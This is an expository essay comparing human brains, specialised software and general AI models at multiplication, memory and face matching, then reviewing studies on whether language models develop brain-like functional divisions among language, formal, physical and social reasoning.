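In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, with no tools and no room to write out steps. The best model got 60.8 per cent right and the worst 25 per cent. Problems without carries were easier. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got two thirds of the problems right when each number had one or two digits, but only 26.5 per cent when each had three.

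That model's answers were wrong by 1.1 per cent on average, so for 47 × 83, which is 3,901, a typical wrong answer would be about 43 too high or too low. When the model got the tens digit wrong, 92.7 per cent of the wrong digits matched the right digit in being odd or even. A random wrong digit would match only four times in nine. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the network keeps track of whether a digit is odd or even more reliably than it keeps track of the digit itself, which would fit the remainders that the 2024 study found. But the pattern was weaker in two related models and absent from the models by Google and Meta, so networks with similar training can evidently learn to multiply in different ways.

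Larger models do better without any help. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, as of July 2026, most of the models studied solved more than 90 per cent of three-digit multiplications without writing any steps, but even the leading models could not do five-digit multiplication this way. Few people could do the three-digit multiplications in their heads, but almost anyone who remembers the school method can do the five-digit ones on paper. Models also do better when they write out the steps.

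Most commercial systems avoid the difficulty by passing the calculation to a program. The developer includes instructions in the model's input describing the available tools and how to format a request. When a user asks for 48,713 × 90,264, the model outputs a line of code. Other software detects the request, runs the code and adds the result, 4,397,030,232, to the text the model is working from, and the model then writes its reply. The network only selects multiplication as the operation and copies the numbers into the code. If it selects multiplication when the question requires division, the program will still calculate correctly, but the result won't answer the question.

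A calculator is still the best at arithmetic, but it can't read a question about the cost of carpeting a house. A general model with a calculator can read the question and get the sum right.

### Memory

Mental arithmetic is hard largely because you have to remember intermediate results. To multiply 487 by 362 in your head, you have to keep 974 in mind while you work out 29,220, and then keep both while you work out 146,100. Working memory, which holds information for immediate use, has room for only about four items at a time. Long-term memory, which includes events, facts and skills, has no known limit of that kind.

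The best evidence that these are separate comes from Henry Molaison, known to researchers as H.M. until his death in 2008. In 1953, when Molaison was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed much of the hippocampus and some nearby tissue from both sides of Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. The seizures became less frequent, but afterwards Molaison formed almost no lasting memories of new events or facts. He could still repeat a short string of digits and hold a conversation, and he remembered much of his early life.

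He could also learn new skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He became good at it over three days, although each day he did not remember doing it before. So the hippocampus is necessary for forming new memories of events, but not for every kind of learning.

Scoville's operation removed more than the hippocampus, so we can't tell from H.M.'s case alone which tissue mattered. A later patient, R.B., had damage mainly to one strip of cells in the hippocampus on each side, and he also had lasting trouble forming new memories, though less than H.M. did. By contrast, in 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described K.F., who could repeat only one or two digits after a head injury but whose long-term learning was normal. His case suggests that new information can reach long-term memory without passing through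 working memory.

A database stores each record at a known place and returns it unchanged. A search engine keeps an index, like the one at the back of a book, to find records by their content. If the index lists pages 4, 19 and 210 for "hippocampus" and pages 4, 57 and 210 for "epilepsy", a search for both words returns the pages on both lists, 4 and 210, without rereading any page. Adding or deleting a page leaves the others unchanged. Damage to the index is more like some kinds of forgetting, since the pages survive but nobody can find them. A database does not generalise from its records. It can return every record of a patient's headaches, but it will not detect that they follow late nights unless somebody writes a program to look for that pattern.

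General models have no hippocampus or database of their own. They have three substitutes, with different strengths.

A model's trained parameters take the place of long-term memory for facts and skills. A model may reproduce passages that it saw many times in training, but its parameters don't store sentences in separate slots. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had retrieved two facts and joined them, which a search engine's index can't do.

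This kind of memory can also produce a made-up answer, whereas a database with no matching record returns nothing. Given the start of a sentence about which sport one Michael Batkin plays, the same model continued with pickleball, although it had no information about any such person. Further training reduces the problem, and when asked the question in a chat, the model replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name.

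The text that the model is currently processing, called its context, serves as its working memory. It includes the user's question, any documents that come with it, and what the model has written so far. In the largest models of 2026, the context can hold hundreds of thousands of words, far more than the four items a person can hold in working memory. A model can also learn from its context in a limited sense. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model can play by them for the rest of the conversation, but it loses them when the conversation ends and the text is gone.

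The third substitute is a store of notes outside the network. Software saves a user's preferences, summaries of earlier conversations or a company's documents, then searches them when a new question arrives and puts the most relevant ones into the model's context. The search may use an ordinary index, or it may turn the question and each note into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and pick the notes whose lists are closest to the question's. In either case, a specialised tool stores and retrieves the notes. The model can use only what the search finds, so a badly written note or a poor search doesn't help it.

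Like H.M., a model without notes has a large stock of old knowledge and can follow a conversation, but keeps no lasting memory of it. H.M. could still improve his skills with practice, whereas a model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. A model with notes is more like H.M. with a diary, who could have read that he met Milner yesterday but would not have come to know her.

Developers could keep training a model as it works. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material destroys what a network learned before. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums with a 1, such as 1 + 4, until it got them all right. They then trained it on sums with a 2, and it soon got the first set wrong. The network used the same parameters for both sets, so each adjustment that improved the new answers could spoil the old ones.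 Mixing old examples with the new ones prevents much of this, but the network then has to repeat a lot of material.

The brain may have its own version of that remedy. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus learns new experiences quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly and so can fit them in among older memories. On this theory, the brain has two memory systems because one network can't both learn fast and keep what it knows. This is a reason to expect AI to need a similar division. AI's version need not resemble a hippocampus, though, and a database of notes already does part of what the hippocampus does.

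Learning from users also poses practical problems. One set of parameters may serve millions of people, so a model that learned from each of them could reveal one person's secrets to another. Developers test a model for safety before release, and the results would be less reliable if the model changed every day. They can train a small set of extra parameters for one customer without changing the main ones, but they usually do this in a separate round of training rather than during a conversation.

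In 2026 AI systems still usually relied on a fixed network, written notes and a new version every so often. As Kelly noted, people are still better at learning from experience. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can usually avoid it on Tuesday without anyone writing it down, and without forgetting how to do the rest of the job.

### Faces

Kelly's squirrel remembers where it put its acorns, and people are similarly good at recognising faces. In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun identified a region on the underside of the temporal lobe that responds much more strongly to faces than to other objects, and named it the fusiform face area. It works with several other regions, including one that responds to changes in facial expression.

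Damage around this region can cause prosopagnosia, or face blindness. Patients can see that something is a face, and may be able to describe its nose and eyes, but they can't tell whose it is. They learn to rely on voices, hair and clothes. C.K., a man with a head injury, had the opposite problem. He could hardly recognise everyday objects but recognised faces as well as anyone else. When shown a painting of a face made out of vegetables, he saw the face but not the vegetables. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated the region directly, passing a weak current through electrodes over the fusiform face area of a man who was awake. He reported that the doctor's face had become distorted but the doctor's clothes had stayed the same.

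Researchers still dispute what the region is for. Isabel Gauthier and others have argued that it helps experts tell similar things apart, and that faces are just a category in which nearly everyone is an expert. The cases of C.K. and patients like him are evidence for a system specific to faces, but they don't show whether evolution or experience produced it.

People take in a face as a whole more than feature by feature, according to earlier research surveyed in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). Forensic examiners, who compare photographs for the police and the courts, learn to examine the shapes of individual features rather than rely on the overall impression. Even untrained reviewers become more accurate when told to look at particular features. So some of the best human performance at identifying strangers comes from partly setting aside the brain's special way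 of seeing faces. "Super-recognisers" are an exception, since they are unusually good at it without training.

A face-matching program has no general knowledge of people. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the NIST scientist whose tests are described in section one, explains the steps. The program finds the face in a photograph and lines it up. A neural network then turns the face into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The program compares the vectors of two photographs to get a similarity score and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold.

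Real vectors often have 512 numbers, but this example uses two. The first photograph becomes (0.6, 0.8), the second (0.8, 0.6) and the third (−0.8, 0.6). One common score multiplies the numbers in the same positions and adds the results. The first and second photographs score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the first and third score −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the program reports that the first two show the same person and the third shows somebody else. During training, the software used many photographs of each of a large number of people to adjust the network's parameters, bringing vectors of the same person together and pushing those of different people apart. To add a new person, an operator only has to store one more vector. The network's parameters don't change, so the network keeps what it learned in training.

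The threshold is a policy choice, because raising it reduces false matches, where the program mistakes two people for one, but increases misses, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. For a phone, a false match rate of one in a million may be low enough. At that rate, a search through photographs of 12 million other people would produce about 12 false matches, so large searches need a higher threshold or a person to check the results.

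NIST tests face recognition programs at a fixed false match rate and measures how many true matches they miss. Neurotechnology, which sells such programs, gives the results as of 19 October 2026 on its page *FRTE 1:1 Verification*. The best program missed 0.20 per cent of matching mugshots at one false match in 100,000. For visa photographs compared with pictures from border crossings, the best program missed 0.14 per cent at one false match in a million. For border pictures compared with those from unattended kiosks, where people often look down or stand partly out of the frame, the best program missed 3.34 per cent and the median program missed 13.17 per cent.

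Progress in recognising faces in good photographs has nearly stopped because there is little left to gain. The best miss rate for mugshots was already 0.21 per cent in March 2023, and many developers now come fairly close. In a March 2026 update to the tests, one newcomer ranked 112th on border pictures but had a miss rate of only 1.08 per cent at a false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

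Grother tested ten face-recognition programs on himself by putting his 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people and searching with earlier and later pictures. Pictures in shadow, from well above or below, and even in full profile brought up the portrait as the first result, though a few difficult pictures failed. He thinks a leading program will always find a person who is in the database if the stored photograph isn't too old and the image is neither manipulated nor very poor.

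The programs are extremely good with suitable pictures, but he notes important exceptions. They often score identical twins as the same person, and tiny, blurred images can produce high scores for people who look nothing alike. False matches are also more common within some groups than others. One program with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000 had a rate of around one in 1,600, in the worst cases, for young men from the same part of the world.

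General models recognise faces much less accurately than specialised programs. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, showed pairs of photographs to open models that take both text and images, and asked whether each pair was the same person. Half of the pairs were, so guessing would score 50 per cent, and many of the models did no better. The best averaged 81.1 per cent, against 97.3 per cent for a program trained only on faces. The gap was widest for photographs taken up to 30 years apart, at 66 per cent against 98 per cent. Greater size did not reliably help, since one model with 32 billion parameters did worse than a model from the same family with 7 billion. Extra training on faces raised another model's average by about two points, still far below the specialised program's.

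That study excluded commercial models for licensing reasons. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) tested Google's Gemini, which was right on 90 per cent of pairs on average but only 80.1 per cent for Asian women. Gemini may therefore be better at matching strangers' faces than the average person, whose error rate is 20 to 30 per cent, although the people and the model were tested on different photographs. Gemini would be useless on its own for searching a database. A matcher that accepted 10 per cent of strangers would return 1.2 million wrong people from a gallery of 12 million.

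The gap grows when false matches have to be rare. In *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) set the false-match rate at one in 10,000 on a collection of 50,000 people. AdaFace, a specialised program, found 99.3 per cent of the true matches, while the best general model found 50.2 per cent. On another collection, leaving hair, shoulders and background in the pictures instead of cropping them out raised one general model's score from 65 to 82 per cent but lowered AdaFace's from 99 to 77 per cent. The general model was using the surroundings, which helps when the face is unclear but is risky when someone has had a haircut. AdaFace's weakness matters little in practice, since software can crop pictures automatically.

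A general model can do better than the specialised tool on the hardest pairs. Sony and colleagues picked 4,000 pairs on which AdaFace's scores were most misleading. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, was right on 74 per cent of them, or 79 per cent excluding the 221 it declined to judge, while AdaFace was right on 42 per cent. The selection was bound to make AdaFace look bad, because half of the pairs were different people with very high AdaFace scores, and it got none of those right. On a larger set of all the available matching pairs and 20,000 random pairs of strangers, combining GPT-4o's scores with AdaFace's brought no improvement. Adding a different general model did help under the strictest settings, so general models may pick up information that specialised ones miss, but this information seems to be needed for only a minority of pairs.

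Giving a general model a tool's output can also make it less accurate. In one experiment, researchers chose 200 pairs of face pictures, half of which the face recognition model AdaFace had judged wrongly. GPT-4o got all 200 right when asked only whether the two pictures showed the same person. When the researchers added a similarity score from "a face recognition model", it got 150 right. When they named AdaFace, gave its verdict and asked for an explanation, it got 116 right and accepted most of AdaFace's mistakes. That last question was leading, but accuracy had already fallen with the second, which wasn't. A general model that calls a tool has to judge when the tool is wrong, and GPT-4o was worse at this than at comparing the faces itself.

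Trained people set a higher standard for programs than the average person does. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) studied combinations of people and programs, using 184 people's answers to 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The group included 57 forensic face examiners, 13 super-recognisers and 31 students. Jonathon Phillips and colleagues had reported in 2018 how these people did alone. They measured the chance that someone rates a pair showing one person higher than a pair showing two, so guessing would score 0.5. The median student scored 0.68 and the median examiner 0.93. The best program, from 2017, scored 0.96. Examiners were close to the best tool of that time, but they need far longer for each pair, and no examiner could look through 12 million photographs.

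### Who is ahead?

Specialised tools still outperform people and general models at fixed jobs where exactness or scale matters, including long multiplication, storing records and searching for faces. General models now match people, and often surpass them, at multiplying without paper and recalling facts on a wide range of subjects. Their clearest advantage over specialised tools is that they can work out from an ordinary question which sum to do or which record to find, then call the tool to do it. This ability helps least with faces, because a photograph needs little interpretation before a face matcher can use it.

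| Subfunction | Person without aids | Specialised tool | General model alone | General model with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Slow, with little room for partial results | Exact until the digits run out | Mostly right on three-digit multiplication, fails on five digits without written steps | Exact, if it sets up the right sum |
| Memory | Learns continually but loses detail | Keeps exact records but draws no conclusions | Knows a great deal, but keeps nothing from a conversation | Can use old notes, if the search finds them |
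| Matching strangers' faces | 20 to 30 per cent errors on average, far fewer for examiners | 0.14 to 3.34 per cent missed by the best programs, with very few false matches | 81 per cent right for the best open model in one test, 90 per cent for Gemini in another | About as good as the tool, with some gains on hard pairs |

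## Do brain-like divisions form when a single network learns?

Some patients have lost arithmetic but kept language. This is evidence that the adult brain has specialised parts, but it doesn't show where those parts come from. If evolution builds them in, a network that starts out uniform has no particular reason to develop the same ones. If they come from learning, a general model that learns similar things might develop similar divisions without an engineer planning them.

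### Innate or learned?

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, hold that much of the mind is innate and specialised. On this view, known as evolved modularity, the mind is "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", each of which solves a problem our ancestors faced, such as recognising faces, finding food or watching for predators. They think people learn mostly by adjusting programs they already have.

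Jacob Cannell defended nearly the opposite view in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on the forum LessWrong. He thinks the genome supplies a general way of learning, a reward system, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and that the brain learns everything else. Both sides accept that adult brains have modules, but they disagree about how much of each module exists before any learning.

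Part of Cannell's case is that the genome can hold only a limited amount of information. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. The genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which can store about 6 billion bits. Even one bit per connection would take more than 16,000 times that, so the genome can't specify each connection and has to build large areas from short rules. But a short rule that sends nerve fibres from the eye to one place and fibres from the ear to another would still divide the brain before the animal had seen or heard anything.

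Cannell concedes that nearly every human brain has the same areas in the same places, which seems to favour evolved modularity. He replies mainly with a ferret experiment that Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT published in 2000. Signals from the eye normally reach the visual cortex through one relay deep in the brain, and signals from the ear reach the auditory cortex through another. In newborn ferrets, the researchers cut the input to the hearing relay and damaged some of the usual targets of the fibres from the eye. Some of these fibres then grew into the hearing relay, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eye.

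Many cells in the rewired auditory cortex came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and they formed a similar but less orderly map of angles. In a companion study, the researchers rewired only one hemisphere and taught the ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, showing the lights only to the normal hemisphere. When a light later appeared where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights, although their sight on that side was poorer than normal.

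This is good evidence that the signals a patch of sensory cortex receives help determine what it does, but much weaker evidence that the whole mind comes from one general learner. Visual and auditory cortex have similar layers, and both find patterns in signals from a sense organ. Nobody has turned auditory cortex into a region for grammar or for working out what other people think. The experiment also required surgery. In an ordinary ferret, development sends the fibres from the eye to the same place every time, which is itself an innate division.

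Later research supports a position between the two. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces had no patches of cortex for faces, though they did have patches for other things, such as hands. Experience of faces therefore seems necessary for a monkey to develop face patches. But in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that people blind from birth have a region that responds to faces they touch, in about the same place as the face region of sighted people, so its location doesn't depend on sight.

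Reading is an especially clear case because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for a reading module to have evolved. Yet literate people have an area for written words in much the same place in the brain. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. They could predict where each child's reading area would be at eight from the child's brain connections at five. Early wiring seems to influence where a specialised area forms, while experience seems to determine much of what it does. Neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail the early wiring contains.

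Artificial networks can show what learning does without such wiring. In a standard language model, all the layers have the same design and the parameters start as random numbers. If such a network develops separate parts for language and reasoning, innate modules aren't necessary for that division, though the brain may still have them.

### From small networks to language models

Researchers first saw networks separate tasks on a small scale. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a network on 20 simple tasks from brain research, such as remembering a direction or comparing two signals. The network developed groups of units that specialised in different processes. In 2022 Katharina Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues trained a network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed a separate system for each, somewhat as the brain has a region for faces. Networks they trained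 on only one of the two tasks did poorly on the other.

In both studies, though, the researchers chose a fixed set of tasks and gave the network the right output for each. A language model is mainly trained on text, without a list of tasks, and grammar, arithmetic and people's motives may all matter in the same paragraph.

Han and colleagues looked for divisions in six such models from the Mistral, Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks of brain regions. Eight tasks test language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and predicting what a short computer program will print. Nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether an iron chain will float, and nine test social reasoning, such as working out how someone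 feels after losing a competition.

Each task consists of pairs of questions that are almost the same but have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". To find out whether a neuron matters, a researcher could run the model on the first phrase, replace that neuron's activation (the number it outputs) with its activation on the second, and check whether "is" becomes more likely. But these models have between 1.3 million and 2.5 million neurons of the kind studied, and this method needs a separate run for each neuron on every pair.

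Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. The software runs the model on both sentences and records each neuron's activation. It then calculates each neuron's gradient, which is how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. The neuron's score for the pair is:

(activation on the first sentence − activation on the second) × gradient

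For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for the sentence with "keys" and 1 for the sentence with "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for "are" by 0.4 (the gradient). The neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron with the same activations but a gradient of zero scores zero, because it responds to the plural without affecting the verb. A neuron with an activation of 2 for both sentences also scores zero, because it doesn't distinguish them. Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 per cent, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

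They then measured the overlap between these lists for every two tasks, dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains, and all six models showed the same pattern. When a program sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone, the groups came close to the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

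Attribution patching assumes that a neuron's effect changes in proportion to its activation, which is only roughly true. The researchers therefore checked the lists by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did a different task, replaced their activations with those from the other question in the pair. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

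| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

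Social reasoning is the weakest case. The ablations hurt social tasks more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One of the models also showed something like the double dissociations that neurologists look for in patients. Han and colleagues asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled a larger set of language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they disabled physical-reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

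Vocabulary alone doesn't explain the larger models' divisions between kinds of reasoning, even though physical questions mention objects and social questions mention people. The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019 that handles the language tasks fairly well but fails nearly all the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 can represent the difference between words about objects and words about feelings, yet it showed only a division between language and everything else, with no clear division between the three kinds of reasoning.

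GPT-2 is less useful as evidence that the divisions develop as a model learns to reason. Attribution patching identifies neurons that make the answers to a pair of questions differ, but GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both. When the answers are the same, the method finds little, however the model is organised internally. Comparing one large model at many stages of its training would be a better test.

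### How separate are the parts?

In a model with two million neurons, where each task's list contains 2,000, an overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same domain share about 460 neurons, so more than three quarters of each list is different. An overlap of 3.0 per cent means that tasks in different domains share about 120. Two random lists would share about 2. Tasks in different domains therefore share far fewer neurons than tasks in the same domain, but still far more than chance would produce.

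The division also fades when the lists include more neurons. When Han and colleagues repeated the comparison with the top 5 per cent, the lists overlapped by 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. In the same imaginary model, each list would have 100,000 neurons. Two tasks would share about 25,000 if they came from the same domain and 18,500 if they didn't, compared with 5,000 by chance. The researchers expected some of this, because larger lists include less important neurons and overlap more anyway. Ablation gave a similar result in the one model where they varied the size of the lists. Disabling the top 5 per cent for a task lowered performance by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 points elsewhere. The networks seem to have small, fairly specialised cores and a much larger set of supporting neurons that many tasks share.

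The damage an ablation does also depends on the method. Giving a neuron its activation from the other question pushes the model towards the wrong answer, which is more harmful than removing the neuron's contribution. When the researchers instead set the neurons to their average activation, one model's loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The losses were still larger within domains than across them, so the evidence that the domains differ is stronger than the evidence for how much they differ.

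The choice of tasks may exaggerate the divisions. Three of the eight language tasks test whether "this" or "these" agrees with a noun, and nine of the 20 formal tasks are arithmetic. Such near-duplicates would share neurons in almost any network. They can't fully explain the divisions, because arithmetic also shares more neurons with computer code than with physical reasoning. Many tasks are also worded similarly. The effect of domain remained when the researchers controlled for the similarity of the prompts, but it was weakest with the measure that best captures the meaning of whole sentences.

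The match with the brain is also partly a hypothesis. Nobody has scanned people doing many of these 46 tasks. Han and colleagues say they assigned each task to a brain network based on what that network usually does. Brain scans do support some of the assignments, including grouping computer code with arithmetic and logic rather than with language.

Another important difference is physical. A brain region is a patch of tissue, so a stroke can destroy it and spare its neighbours. In the models, neurons for all four domains are mixed together, mostly in the middle and later layers, and only the language neurons are also common in the early ones. The neurons in a layer have no meaningful positions, so no part of a layer corresponds to a lobe. The models resemble the brain in which tasks share neurons, not in where those neurons are.

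These results provide evidence about division but almost none about proportion. The researchers took the same number of top neurons for every task in a model, so the lists can't show whether arithmetic uses more of the network than social reasoning does. They also chose tasks the models could already do, with average accuracy between 81 and 85 per cent in each domain, which hides any natural differences in ability.

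### Studies that found weaker divisions

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tests whether models separate the form of language from its use. Neuroscientists have found that the brain's language network responds to both grammar and word meaning, but not to arithmetic or reasoning about other people. Hanna and colleagues gave ten tasks to five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks were about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and five used language to do something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box.

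For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can do most of the task without the rest of the network. They ranked the connections by estimated importance and kept adding them until the circuit recovered at least 85 per cent of the whole model's performance while the rest of the network carried corrupted signals. This is a stricter test than ablation alone, which can show that a task depends on a part of the network but not that the part can do most of the task.

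Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits for form and use overlapped little, with a median of 11 per cent. But the circuits for different tasks on form overlapped only slightly more, at 15 per cent. Most tasks had largely separate circuits, except for near-duplicates such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country. So the researchers found no single language network like the brain's.

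A division did appear when the researchers tried one task's circuit on another task. Circuits for form recovered a median of 11 per cent of the performance on other form tasks, and circuits for use recovered 14 per cent on other use tasks. On tasks of the other kind, the medians were 1 and 5 per cent. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, all the form tasks fell into one group. Two circuits can share few connections but still share the most important ones, which would explain why the two tests gave different results. Even so, a circuit that recovers 11 per cent of the performance on a similar task is far from a general-purpose language module.

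These models were much smaller than the ones Han and colleagues studied, and the circuits consisted of connections rather than neurons. Either difference may explain why the later study found a clearer grouping of language tasks.

Another approach borrows the localiser, which neuroscientists use to find brain regions. A volunteer in a scanner reads sentences and then strings of made-up words, and the regions that respond more to sentences count as language regions. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to language models. They disabled the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to sentences, then prompted the models with "The quick brown fox". The models produced nonsense, but when the same number of randomly chosen units were disabled instead, they still continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" or something close to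 it.

The researchers found language units in every model they tested. They looked for reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones, but only three of ten models had units whose removal particularly harmed performance on hard maths problems. They looked for social reasoning units by comparing stories about people's false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs, and found them in four of ten models. Without their language units, the models couldn't understand any written question. This differs from the brain, because patients with damage to its language regions can often still calculate or reason about other people.

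Hanna and colleagues doubt that the method had found a language network. In language models, a few neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is likely to pick these out, and setting them to zero can ruin a model's performance on any task, which would explain the nonsense. But setting neurons to zero doesn't always do such general damage. Han and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, not just by differences in activation. When they set one model's language neurons to zero, its accuracy fell by 8.5 points on other language tasks but by only 0.7 points in other domains.

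*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of the localiser, on 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters. Disabling the units that the localisers picked did no more damage than disabling random ones. On one set of mathematical problems, disabling the least active units did the most harm. Disabling the arithmetic localiser's units even hurt social reasoning more than disabling the social localiser's units did. The most likely explanation is that the localiser doesn't find the right units, since the social version compares only ten stories of each kind. But the study shows that a contrast that works in a brain scanner may not work on a language model, so the three and four models out of ten are not much evidence either way.

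All of these studies started with categories from neuroscience or linguistics, but others have looked for modules first and then asked what they do. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) examined three variants of Llama 2, a model from 2023. The researchers measured which components mattered for a range of question sets, linked the question sets to the mental skills they require, and used a program to find clusters. The components formed clusters with distinct mixtures of skills, but the clusters of skills didn't match human categories such as memory, language and social cognition. Training only the components associated with a skill gave no clear advantage over training the same number of randomly chosen ones, and training the whole network worked best.

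Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, sorted the neurons of three small Qwen models into modules according to which texts activated them. Their method puts every neuron in exactly one module and favours modules of similar size. It would therefore produce separate modules even if most neurons did several jobs, so the separation is not evidence that the models themselves are divided this way.

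General models develop some functional specialisation, and in the largest models studied it resembles the brain's broad divisions. The evidence is strongest for a separation between language and reasoning and for the grouping of arithmetic, code and logic, and weakest for social reasoning. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledged that a single network might match specialised systems by developing specialisation internally. These results make that more plausible, but none of the studies compares a model's parts with the best specialised tools.

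### Comparing models with brain scans

A model could have a part for social reasoning that works nothing like the brain's. Researchers can use brain scans to compare what the two parts represent. In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) made versions of three general models that each specialised in one of six domains: the senses, space, numbers, reasoning, social life and abstract ideas. They made some versions by instructing the model to focus on the domain, and others by training it further on text about the domain.

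The researchers used scans of 62 people from three earlier studies. In two, people listened to stories, and in the third they read passages one sentence at a time. The researchers gave each expert the same words and fitted a formula that predicts activity in each small part of the brain from the model's activations. They tested the formula on stories or sentences left out of the fitting. Then, for each brain region, they ranked the six experts by how much better each predicted that region than the rest of the brain. If expertise made no difference, each expert would have an average rank of 3.5 out of 6 in its own region, such as the social region for the social expert.

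The matching experts did better than chance in all 18 combinations of model, type of expert and set of scans, and the result was statistically significant in 12. Their average rank was about 1.9 in the strongest case and 3.4 in the weakest, which is hardly better than chance. The 18 results are not independent, because they come from the same three models and the same 62 people.

Changes unrelated to mental skills did not have this effect. Sourati and colleagues trained some versions on text in unusual styles, such as pirate English, and told others to be experts on subjects such as restoring typewriters. Training on unusual styles changed the model's representations nearly four times as much as specialising in mental skills did, but the differences did not line up with the brain regions in the same way. Vocabulary explains part of the match, however. In two of nine comparisons, adding a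 list of words from each domain worked at least as well as telling the model to be an expert.

The differences were also very small. Correlations between predicted and actual brain activity were only 0.00015 to 0.0065 higher for the matching expert, and specialising a model hardly changed how well it predicted the brain as a whole. The experts also did not develop spontaneously, since the researchers made them. The most relevant finding for a single general network is that instructing the model worked about as well as training it further. An instruction doesn't change any parameters, so the original model must already have had representations that somewhat resemble activity in the different brain regions.

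More capable models represent information more like the brain does. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, compared 630 models with brain scans and found a correlation of 0.89 between language models' performance and the similarity of their representations to brain activity. But two systems can represent a scene in similar ways without having similar parts, so this is not evidence that the models have brain-like divisions.

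### Why would a network divide itself?

Han and colleagues suggest that tasks separate because they would otherwise interfere with each other. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective story may require grammar, deduction from clues, an understanding of the suspects' motives and some idea of where a bullet could have come from. If the same neurons carried all this information at once, the model could confuse one kind with another. Learning causes a second kind of interference, the catastrophic forgetting that McCloskey and Cohen found, because an adjustment that makes the model better at inferring motives might make it worse at working out a bullet's path.

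Suppose one parameter serves two tasks, and the first works best when the parameter is 1 and the second when it is −1. Training on a mixture of both pulls the parameter towards 0, which suits neither task. With a separate parameter for each task, both can reach their best value. But if both tasks work best at 1, they can share a parameter, and the network can use the other one for something else. Interference should therefore separate tasks that need conflicting parameter values, but not tasks that need the same calculation. This fits the finding that sums written in digits and sums written in words use many of the same neurons.

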